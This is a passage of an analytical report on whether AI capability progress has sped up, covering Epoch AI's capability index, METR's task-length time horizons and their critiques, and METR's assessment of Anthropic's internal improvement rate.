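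The researchers also prepared the data in four ways, partly to check that they weren't mistaking more frequent model releases for faster progress. One version filled in the days between releases with a sloping line, so that ten small upgrades counted the same as one large one. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

Progress on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index had sped up since 2023, and fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts overall. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single line for all models gave the best forecasts.

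The forecasting test was stricter than a comparison of fit, but it gave the reasoning split one advantage. The researchers already knew when reasoning models had arrived and that scores had jumped at about that time, which a forecaster in mid-2024 would not have known.

### The role of reasoning models

The labels also cover several changes whose effects the trend lines can't separate. Epoch AI notes that models began to write out their reasoning in the same few months that companies gave them more computing power to answer each question and used more reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts.

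In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the trends to 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. When OpenAI released the first reasoning models on September 12, 2024, the trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the line for other models. At 6 points a year, a gain of that size would have taken about nine months.

The jump probably explains why the earlier analysis dated the break to April 2024, five months before any reasoning model came out. That analysis required its two lines to meet. If we extend the September 2026 line for reasoning models backwards, it crosses the other line in February 2024, but that doesn't mean anything changed then. A dating error may also have made the break appear earlier. The first dataset gives Gemini 1.5 Pro a score of 132.3 and a date of May 2024. The newer one lists two versions, with scores of 127.2 for May and 132.7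 for September, so the first analysis seems to have dated the September version's score to May.

However, reasoning models may not account for the whole acceleration. Comparing their 14 points a year with 6 for non-reasoning models probably exaggerates the difference they made, because the non-reasoning trend starts with GPT-4 and so includes the lull that followed. The best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points in almost a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11 points in the next year, up to GPT-4.5. Each score is uncertain by several points, but together they suggest that progress in non-reasoning models was speeding up too, perhaps because they shared some of the new training methods.

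### A single speed-up or continuing acceleration

The April study didn't establish whether progress had sped up once or was still speeding up, because several curves that keep bending upward forecast nearly as well as the two lines. Epoch AI tested how stable the rankings were by leaving out one observation, or one-tenth of the daily data, at a time, and this often changed which curve ranked first.

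A simplified example shows why the data can't yet decide. Suppose that the best score rises by 6 points a year for 18 months and then by 14 points a year for another 18, with no jump in between. The best-fitting quadratic stays within about 1.1 points of this broken line for the entire three years. Measurement error is larger than that, since the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the best model in the September 2026 data, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. But the two forecasts soon separate:

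| Time after the data end | Quadratic's lead over the broken line |
|---|---|
| Six months | 3 points |
| One year | 7 points |
| Two years | 18 points |

After two years, the broken line would still be rising by 14 points a year and the quadratic by more than 27. If 5 points correspond to one doubling of task length, as they roughly did when the index began, an 18-point difference means models could handle tasks about 12 times as long. A six-month forecasting test can do little to settle this disagreement, because the forecasts differ greatly only later.

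Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the paper by Ho and colleagues, acknowledges that the paper's method for detecting accelerations looks for a single breakpoint, though a real acceleration might be more gradual.

Recent data slightly favor a single speed-up over continued acceleration, at least up to the summer of 2026. All 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, lie within about two points of the straight line. By mid-August the line had reached 164.5, but the record was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5. If progress on the index were accelerating strongly, the newest models should have risen above the line.

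Epoch AI's trend projects a score of about 168 for the next record-setting model in mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164 to 174. A score above 174 would suggest another speed-up, provided it came from the same version of the index. A model's score can shift as new results come in, even if the model itself hasn't changed. For example, o3-pro fell from 148.8 in the December 2025 dataset to 147.5 in the September 2026 one. The trend is also based on models that outsiders can test, whereas Anthropic's own version of the index, the AECI, includes unreleased ones.

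### The exception of WeirdML V2

The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming. Companies have worked especially hard on these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose results are harder to check. If a model improved quickly at proving theorems but slowly at judging which research projects are worth funding, these measures would mostly reflect the faster improvement.

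The speed-up may be narrower still, because none was detected on WeirdML V2, which is also a programming test with automatic scoring. Epoch AI suggests that the test's unusual conditions explain the difference. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and recent training hasn't focused on working under such limits. If so, progress sped up on the kinds of programming that companies trained models for. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real speed-up could have gone undetected.

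Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, the method used to calculate these indices makes them unsuitable for studying long-term trends in different fields. They also leave out writing, law, management and most other work where answers are not easy to check.

Another explanation for the exception, from Lewis, is that changes in the tests produced some of the apparent acceleration. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning. Lewis estimates that their slopes are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks, or twice as steep without a statistical adjustment that pulls the estimates together.

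The ECI formula should correct for this, because a given rise in score on a steeper benchmark adds fewer ECI points. But the correction works only if all benchmarks follow the same S-curve and test the same general ability. If the newer ones depend more on reasoning, the ECI becomes partly a measure of reasoning, and reasoning models gain points faster.

WeirdML V2 is a single test, so adding new benchmarks can't have changed its scale, and it shows no break. The mathematics index has one component from before 2024, with a slope 30% to 40% lower than the rest. Lewis thinks the index's break looks smaller than the ECI's, but admits this could be wishful thinking. METR's time horizon combines a set of very short tasks with longer ones, and progress on it speeds up at about the point where models move from the short tasks to the longer ones. If the same flaw affects the ECI, the mathematics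 index and METR's time horizon, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems.

Lewis calls this account far from conclusive, and the arrival of new tests can't explain everything. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, while its non-reasoning GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 two months later. A change in benchmarks in those two months is unlikely to account for the 5-point gap, though a selection of tests that favors reasoning could have widened it.

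A better check would use a broad set of tasks, mostly outside mathematics and programming, that had stayed the same since 2023. Epoch AI says too few benchmarks can span enough generations of models, which limits its analysis.

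## The length of tasks that AI can complete

Points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have no everyday meaning, so it is hard to picture what a steeper line represents. METR's time horizon instead measures the tasks AI can complete by the hours of work they take a human. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's graph the most famous chart in AI. People cite it as evidence that progress is exponential, that it is about to take off, and that it is about to level off.

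### How METR measures the time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. A computer can score all of the tasks.

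Kwa and colleagues first measured how long the tasks take people. They hired skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average, who spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. They defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken by everyone who succeeded. If one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. For 21 tasks, the researchers estimated the time themselves.

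They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and recorded each attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks with a continuous score, an attempt counted as a success if it reached a level set by human performance.

Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each model's results. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people a time $t$, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is $h$, since $p$ is one half when $t$ equals $h$. A computer finds the values of $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the successes and failures. For a model with a two-hour horizon and a $\beta$ of 0.86, the curve gives these chances:

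| Length of task for a person | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 40 hours | 7% |

The formula is close to the one behind the ECI, except that METR sets a task's difficulty in advance, based on how long it takes humans, instead of inferring it from AI scores.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's time horizon is not how long it can work on its own. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The paper also explains that a 50% horizon does not mean a model has an even chance of completing every task of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

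### The doubling time and its revision

The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). But o3 was further above the line than chance would easily explain, which suggests that growth sped up in 2024.

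In January 2026, METR released a revised set of 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, partly because METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. For later periods it fell:

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

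A doubling time of 196 days means 3.6-fold growth a year, and one of 89 days means 17-fold growth. On both sets of tasks, the doubling time is shorter for periods that begin later, so the speed-up doesn't depend on the revision, although its size does. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

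Because only a few models set the recent pace, opinions about it have changed quickly. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, only somewhat faster than before. He had seen reasonable arguments that the horizon might already have reached eight hours, but it was still far shorter. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of about 24 hours. Weeks later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

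### Measurements near the top of the scale

The estimates become less precise as the horizon gets longer. The table gives METR's January 2026 figures for the first four models and its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
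| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so its results fit a wide range of horizons almost equally well. The revised set has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR timed people on only five of those, and the lengths of the rest are estimates. In May 2026 METR added Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

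This matters most when estimating the latest pace from the graph. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5, and the estimated time horizon rose from 5.3 hours to 12, which implies a doubling about every 65 days. If the newer model's true horizon were at the bottom of its interval, there would have been no growth, and if it were at the top, the horizon would have doubled about every three weeks. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artifact.

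Noise matters less over a longer period. The horizon rose 12-fold in the year or so between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 97 days. Using the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 144 days, still well under seven months. Growth therefore appears faster than it was before 2024 even after allowing for noise, but the noise is too large to establish that it sped up again in 2026.

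METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, with these tasks included, some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

### Why the curve might bend upward

A simple model shows why the horizon might grow exponentially in the first place. Suppose a task is a chain of steps, a model gets each step right with probability $q$, and one mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete half the time is

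$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln q} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-q}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, $n$ is 69, rising to 138 at 99.5% and 277 at 99.75%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of the chain, so if errors fall by the same percentage every year, task length grows exponentially even though the yearly gains in accuracy get smaller.

For growth to be superexponential, the error rate would have to fall faster and faster, or mistakes would have to stop ruining the whole task. The main argument that this will happen is that skills learned for shorter tasks carry over to longer ones. To get from ten-minute tasks to a whole day's work, a model has to learn to plan, test its work and recover from mistakes. It has already learned most of that by the time it can complete a week-long project, and a month-long project may require the same skills for longer. Each doubling would then take less improvement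 than the one before, so task length would double faster and faster even if models improved at a steady rate.

If AI models eventually do at least as well as people on tasks of any length, their time horizon will be infinite. An exponential curve never becomes infinite, so the time horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

If each doubling takes even 10% less time than the one before, growth is hyperbolic. With a first doubling of four months, the curve would become infinite after 40 months.

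The counterargument is that long projects may require skills that short ones never test. Someone working for six months has to choose which problems are worth solving, keep track of decisions made long ago, and notice when an early assumption was wrong. These skills are also harder to train through reinforcement learning, since a six-month project gives only one result every six months. The end-point argument is sounder, but it doesn't establish when the upward bend begins, which could be at a horizon of one week or ten years.

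Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems, without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises by a roughly constant amount with each doubling. The increase in difficulty from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much smaller than from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length.

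If skills carried over in the way the argument requires, difficulty should level off among the longest tasks, but Fithian finds the flat stretch among short ones. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because METR has few tasks longer than a day and guessed how long most of its long tasks take.

Fithian's result also means that the speed-up of 2024 probably exaggerates how much the best models improved. Their horizon rose from about 6 minutes with GPT-4o in May to about 40 minutes with o1 in December, but most of that rise was across the flat stretch. The horizon has kept doubling about every three months since then, on tasks where each doubling is harder. So by Fithian's measure, the models' underlying ability has probably improved faster since 2024 than during it.

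### AI 2027's line

The best-known superexponential forecast is in *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025. It uses the 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, reported in August that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, up from a previous best of 20. Another user replied that *AI 2027*'s line reached four hours by the end of the year, nearly ten times as long, and called GPT-5's result strong evidence against the superexponential model. The commenter doubted that any model released that year would close the gap.

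No model reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the forecast date. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest 50% horizon in METR's January 2026 figures, at 5.3 hours, and 80% horizons are typically four to six times shorter. But Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR published that measurement in May 2026, so the forecast was at most about five months too early. GPT-5 was therefore much weaker evidence against the trend line than it seemed in August 2025.

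The line gets much steeper after that. Naam reads it as reaching tasks that take people months by November 2026. He estimates the actual 80% horizon from ECI scores, using the rule that five points make one doubling. His figures imply a horizon of about six hours for Google's models and nine for OpenAI's. One month of work is about 167 hours, so the line was at least four doublings too high.

That comparison is partly circular. If the best ECI scores rise in a straight line and every five points double the estimated horizon, the estimate has to grow exponentially. If long tasks tend to get easier, the number of points per doubling would change, but the rule keeps it fixed. A proper test needs direct measurements of horizons longer than a day. Still, the rule would have to be very inaccurate for the original line to be right, and the people who proposed that line have since updated their forecasts.

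### The S-curve and its ceiling

*AI 2027* predicted that the curve would bend upward, but Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that it might already be flattening. They fitted an S-curve to METR's original estimates for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (released in November 2025). The curve's midpoint, or inflection point, falls on June 6, 2025.

They don't state the ceiling, but the formula gives it. At the midpoint $t_0$ the exponent is zero, so

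$$h(t_0) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{0}} = \frac{K}{2}$$

The ceiling $K$ is twice the horizon at the curve's midpoint, which falls in early June 2025. METR measured horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July. The curve typically misses the data by about five minutes, so it must have been at roughly 100 to 110 minutes in early June. The ceiling is therefore 200 to 220 minutes, or about three and a half hours.

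METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the S-curve's ceiling, at 289 minutes on the original tasks, but its confidence interval extended down to 110 minutes. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours, is more than three times the ceiling, but it uses the revised tasks, which gave GPT-5 a 55% longer horizon than the original ones. Raising the ceiling by 55% to allow for this puts it between 5.2 and 5.7 hours, near the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, is nearly three times even this raised ceiling, so the plain S-curve failed within months.

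It also has the wrong shape. The percentage growth rate of an S-curve is

$$\frac{1}{h}\frac{dh}{dt} = c\left(1 - \frac{h}{K}\right)$$

which falls from the start, so the doubling time can only get longer. METR found that it got shorter.

### Errors in minutes and errors in doublings

A curve with the wrong shape could fit well because of how Ge and colleagues measured the fit. They chose the S-curve that minimized the squared error in minutes, while METR had minimized the squared error in the logarithm of minutes. The two methods care about very different mistakes. For example:

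| | GPT-4 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate | 5.4 minutes | 173 minutes |
| A curve's value | 0.2 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Error in minutes | 5.2 | 23 |
| Error in doublings | 4.8 | 0.2 |

Measured in minutes, the curve's error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is larger than its error on GPT-4, and counts about 20 times as much after squaring. On a log scale, the GPT-4 error counts more than 500 times as much as the other, because the curve is wrong there by a factor of 27. The example is realistic, since an S-curve that passes through 105 minutes in June 2025 and about 170 that November puts GPT-4 at around ten seconds. Measured in minutes, that mistake adds almost nothing to the total error, so the fit is largely determined by the last few models and barely affected by anything before 2024. Those last few models happened to lie close to a straight line, as the middle of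 an S-curve does.

Measuring a fit's errors in doublings suits these data better than measuring them in minutes, because the uncertainty is roughly proportional to the estimate. METR's confidence interval ran from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in each case from about half the estimate to about twice it. Fitting in minutes gives the most influence to the points with the largest errors, which are those for recent models. The argument for doing so is that a slowdown would first appear in those models, and someone who wants to know how many hours of work AI can take over may care about errors in hours.

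Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. They acknowledge that such comparisons are unfair, since each curve was fitted to minimize a different error. The S-curve also has an extra parameter.

METR rejects S-curves for another reason. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. This makes any particular ceiling hard to trust, but it also means data from before a slowdown can't rule out a ceiling.

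### Two S-curves multiplied together

The more interesting proposal by Ge and colleagues separates a model's base ability from its reasoning. In simplified notation, a reasoning model's horizon is

$$h = \gamma_1\,b(t)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\,r(t)\bigr)$$

where $b$ and $r$ are S-curves that level off at 1, and $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set their importance. For models without reasoning, the last factor is 1. The idea is that companies first improved base models by making them bigger, and when that became too expensive, reasoning took over. Their fit puts the midpoint for base ability in November 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in June 2026.

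They also prove that the product of any set of S-curves whose midpoints come at regular intervals grows exponentially before the first midpoint, then at a falling percentage rate until the last, and then levels off. Continued growth therefore depends on new breakthroughs, which Kurzweil expected to keep arriving.

The two-part model does better than the plain S-curve because the arrival of reasoning can temporarily shorten the doubling time. Its forecast stays close to METR's seven-month trend until July 2026, then falls below it. Starting from 173 minutes in November 2025, that trend reaches about 6.4 hours at the start of July. Reasoning would be just past its midpoint by then. If base ability had nearly levelled off, the ceiling would therefore be at most about 13 hours, or 20 hours after the same 55% allowance for the revised tasks.

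Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, falls between those figures, so its result doesn't show whether the models have passed the ceiling. But the models reached 16 hours sooner than the forecast allowed. For early May 2026, the trend predicts 5.3 hours, or about 8 with the allowance, half of what METR measured. METR's old trend was just as wrong, because neither forecast included the faster growth since 2024.

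Ge and colleagues mainly wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile. Later measurements have not matched their specific curves. Their broader suggestion that reasoning may have given progress a temporary boost is still unresolved.

### Whether the human times are right

Critics of METR's graph have mostly disputed the hours on its vertical axis. Some of the errors they allege would change the line's level, and others would change its slope, which is what matters for acceleration. If every task really takes a person one-tenth of the time METR recorded, every horizon is ten times too long. Correcting this would move the whole line down by the same distance on a log scale, and the doubling time wouldn't change. Models would reach any given horizon 3.3 doublings later, which is about 21 months at the old pace and 10 months at the pace since 2024.

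In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of people. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and METR says they averaged about five years' experience. They were probably faster than typical programmers, but they were new to each project. Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of this unfamiliarity on a few real jobs from METR's own software, and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. AI models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore advises people to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire two hours. A 16-hour horizon might correspond to only one to three hours of work for someone who knows the project well.

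A constant error of this kind affects only the level of the trend, but an error that depends on the length of the task changes the slope. For example, recorded times might be too short for easy tasks and too long for hard ones, so that true time is proportional to recorded time raised to the power 0.8. Each recorded doubling would then be only 0.8 of a true doubling, and the true doubling time would be 25% longer than the recorded one.

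Something similar may have happened on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Using time estimates made by others for those tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on the researchers' own tasks. They suggest that the estimates for the easier repairs were shorter than the time contractors would take.

METR's longest tasks carry the same risk, because it timed people on so few of them. If it has overestimated their lengths by a factor of two relative to the shorter tasks, one of the 3.6 doublings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 is not real, and the doubling time for that year would be about 133 days instead of 97. METR may also have underestimated some lengths. In the two sets that contain the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, and METR counts only the successes.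 If the slower workers gave up on the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short.

The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks but thinks human time is the wrong measure of difficulty for AI. One of METR's tasks, a payment-processing program with a 3,000-word specification, takes an expert nearly 24 hours, while chatbots have made mistakes counting the letters in "strawberry", which takes a person a moment. Across METR's tasks, human time predicts AI success well, accounting for 83% of the variation in average success rates, but individual tasks of the same length still differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. A different selection of tasks would raise or lower all the models' horizons together, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than its level.

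### The 50% standard

Marcus also objects to the 50% success standard, which few employers would accept from a worker. METR replies that a stricter standard shortens the time horizon without changing the trend. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207.

The logistic curve shows when this should hold. Solving it for the length at which a model succeeds with probability $p$ gives

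$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If $\beta$ stays the same from one model to the next, every success-rate standard gives the same doubling time, but the horizons themselves can differ greatly. With a $\beta$ of 0.86, the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of it. A model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about five minutes.

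Nobody has confirmed that last figure. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. It expects a similar trend at high reliability, but this is an extrapolation from the 50% and 80% figures. The 99% horizon may matter more than the other two for companies that want to leave AI agents unsupervised.

### Tidy tasks and training for the test

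Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic, which METR acknowledges. A computer has to be able to score them, so they leave little room for judgment. They don't involve working with others, and they rarely penalize mistakes or limit resources.

Kwa and colleagues checked whether this matters by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier half and the tidier half, with no sign of a plateau on either. This again suggests an error in the level of the trend, not its slope, at least up to early 2025 and for tasks that a computer could still score. The level seems to be a good deal lower for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 46% success on the company's own two-to-four-hour tasks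 in October.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, such as self-driving and operating a computer, using less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends, but the length of tasks that AI could complete varied widely between areas. METR expects these lengths to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

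The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgment. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One round of results can't show whether, or how fast, models are improving at such work. Even if they are improving quickly, the tests they design could all be useless until the models pass some threshold.

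The most serious doubt about the slope, as with the ECI, is about training. METR keeps most of its tasks private, so companies can't simply train on the answers, but they can train on thousands of similar programming problems. If companies have put a growing share of their effort into such problems since 2024, the time horizon could speed up without a comparable speed-up in other areas. METR's results for other areas only partly address this doubt, because they date from July 2025 and many of those tasks have results that a computer can check.

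This kind of training could also make the speed-up temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay that puts recent growth at tenfold a year, predicts a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on computing. A company that raises this share from 1% to 50% can increase its reinforcement learning 50-fold without a bigger budget, but after that, its reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than its total computing.

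## Anthropic's rate of improvement, measured from internal data

The AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, covers unreleased models, which may be months ahead of the ones outsiders can test. It also adds internal benchmarks to public ones, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. AECI scores are the main public evidence that Anthropic's progress sped up in 2026.

### The Mythos Preview jump

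The dispute began with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026. Until then, Anthropic's best models had followed a straight line on the AECI. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February and Mythos Preview about 161. Anthropic gained those 8 points in two months, compared with the roughly six months they would have taken at the earlier pace.

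As Epoch AI had done with the ECI, Anthropic estimated the speed-up by fitting two lines, and the result depended heavily on which model it chose as the breakpoint:

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint hardly changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one, because the second line then covers only two months and nearly all of its rise comes from one model. Over such a short period, the slope also depends on the announcement date. The later slope of 67.4 points a year reflects a rise of about 11 points in two months. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the slope would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio 2.9.

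Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public ECI and found that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend. A commenter on Benjamin Todd's review of the evidence pointed out that this finding and the earlier one used the same Anthropic scores. The conversion only added a comparison with OpenAI's and Google's models. The two findings could both be right, even though they appear to conflict. If Anthropic had been behind its competitors and then caught up, its own scores would jump while the industry's best score stayed on trend.

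The conversion was also rough. Forecasting AI Futures noticed that the converted score for Claude 3 Opus didn't match the public one. Todd had heard that Anthropic's scores were slightly too high because it had assigned the reference score of 130 to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Explanations for the jump

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations. Mythos Preview may have been a fluke, Anthropic may simply have caught up, or it may have used an unusually large amount of computing power to train the model. The model costs about five times as much to use as earlier ones, which suggests it is about five times as large, and a company can't keep increasing the size of its training runs at that rate. If any of these explanations is right, progress should return to something like its old pace.

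The faster pace could continue if the jump came from general skills that carry over to longer tasks, or from AI making Anthropic's researchers much more productive. Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke, catching up or extra computing power, but couldn't rule any explanation out.

AI assistance is probably the weakest explanation for this jump, since researchers had to build Mythos Preview with the help of older models. In February, the median Anthropic researcher in a survey reported being twice as productive with Opus 4.6, which wouldn't be enough to triple the pace of progress even if accurate. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, though it admitted it could say little publicly to support this. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend, but Mythos Preview had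 probably arrived too late to help much in building it.

Todd suggested checking the jump against METR's 80% time horizon. Opus 4.6's horizon was about one hour, and the AECI implied about six hours for Mythos Preview. The measured horizon was about four hours. That is still two doublings in two months, whereas Forecasting AI Futures estimates that each doubling had been taking three to four months. So the jump was probably real, though perhaps smaller than the AECI suggested.

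Revenue was harder to interpret. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster even if neither company speeds up. Anthropic did grow much faster than tenfold a year in early 2026, at a rate Todd thinks it can't sustain.

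### METR's assessment

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and published its assessment on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR had unusually broad access, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code volume and spending on AI agents. It also conducted about 15 interviews, which by agreement excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic withheld data altogether.

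METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the technical document published with the model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Three of these, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

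Results from the new models also help settle the argument about breakpoints. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, almost exactly what Anthropic estimated in April with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5. Over the six months after Mythos Preview, that pace adds about 14 points, compared with 8 at the old pace and 34 at 67.4 points a year. The 4.28-fold speed-up therefore came mostly from measuring one jump over two months, but progress has remained faster than its old rate.

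The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one analysis. When METR analyzed the data in other reasonable ways, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

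METR based its overall judgment on the benchmark trend and on evidence it couldn't publish. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Team members disagreed, although most who worked on the project accepted the estimate of about two.

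### A jump or a steeper trend

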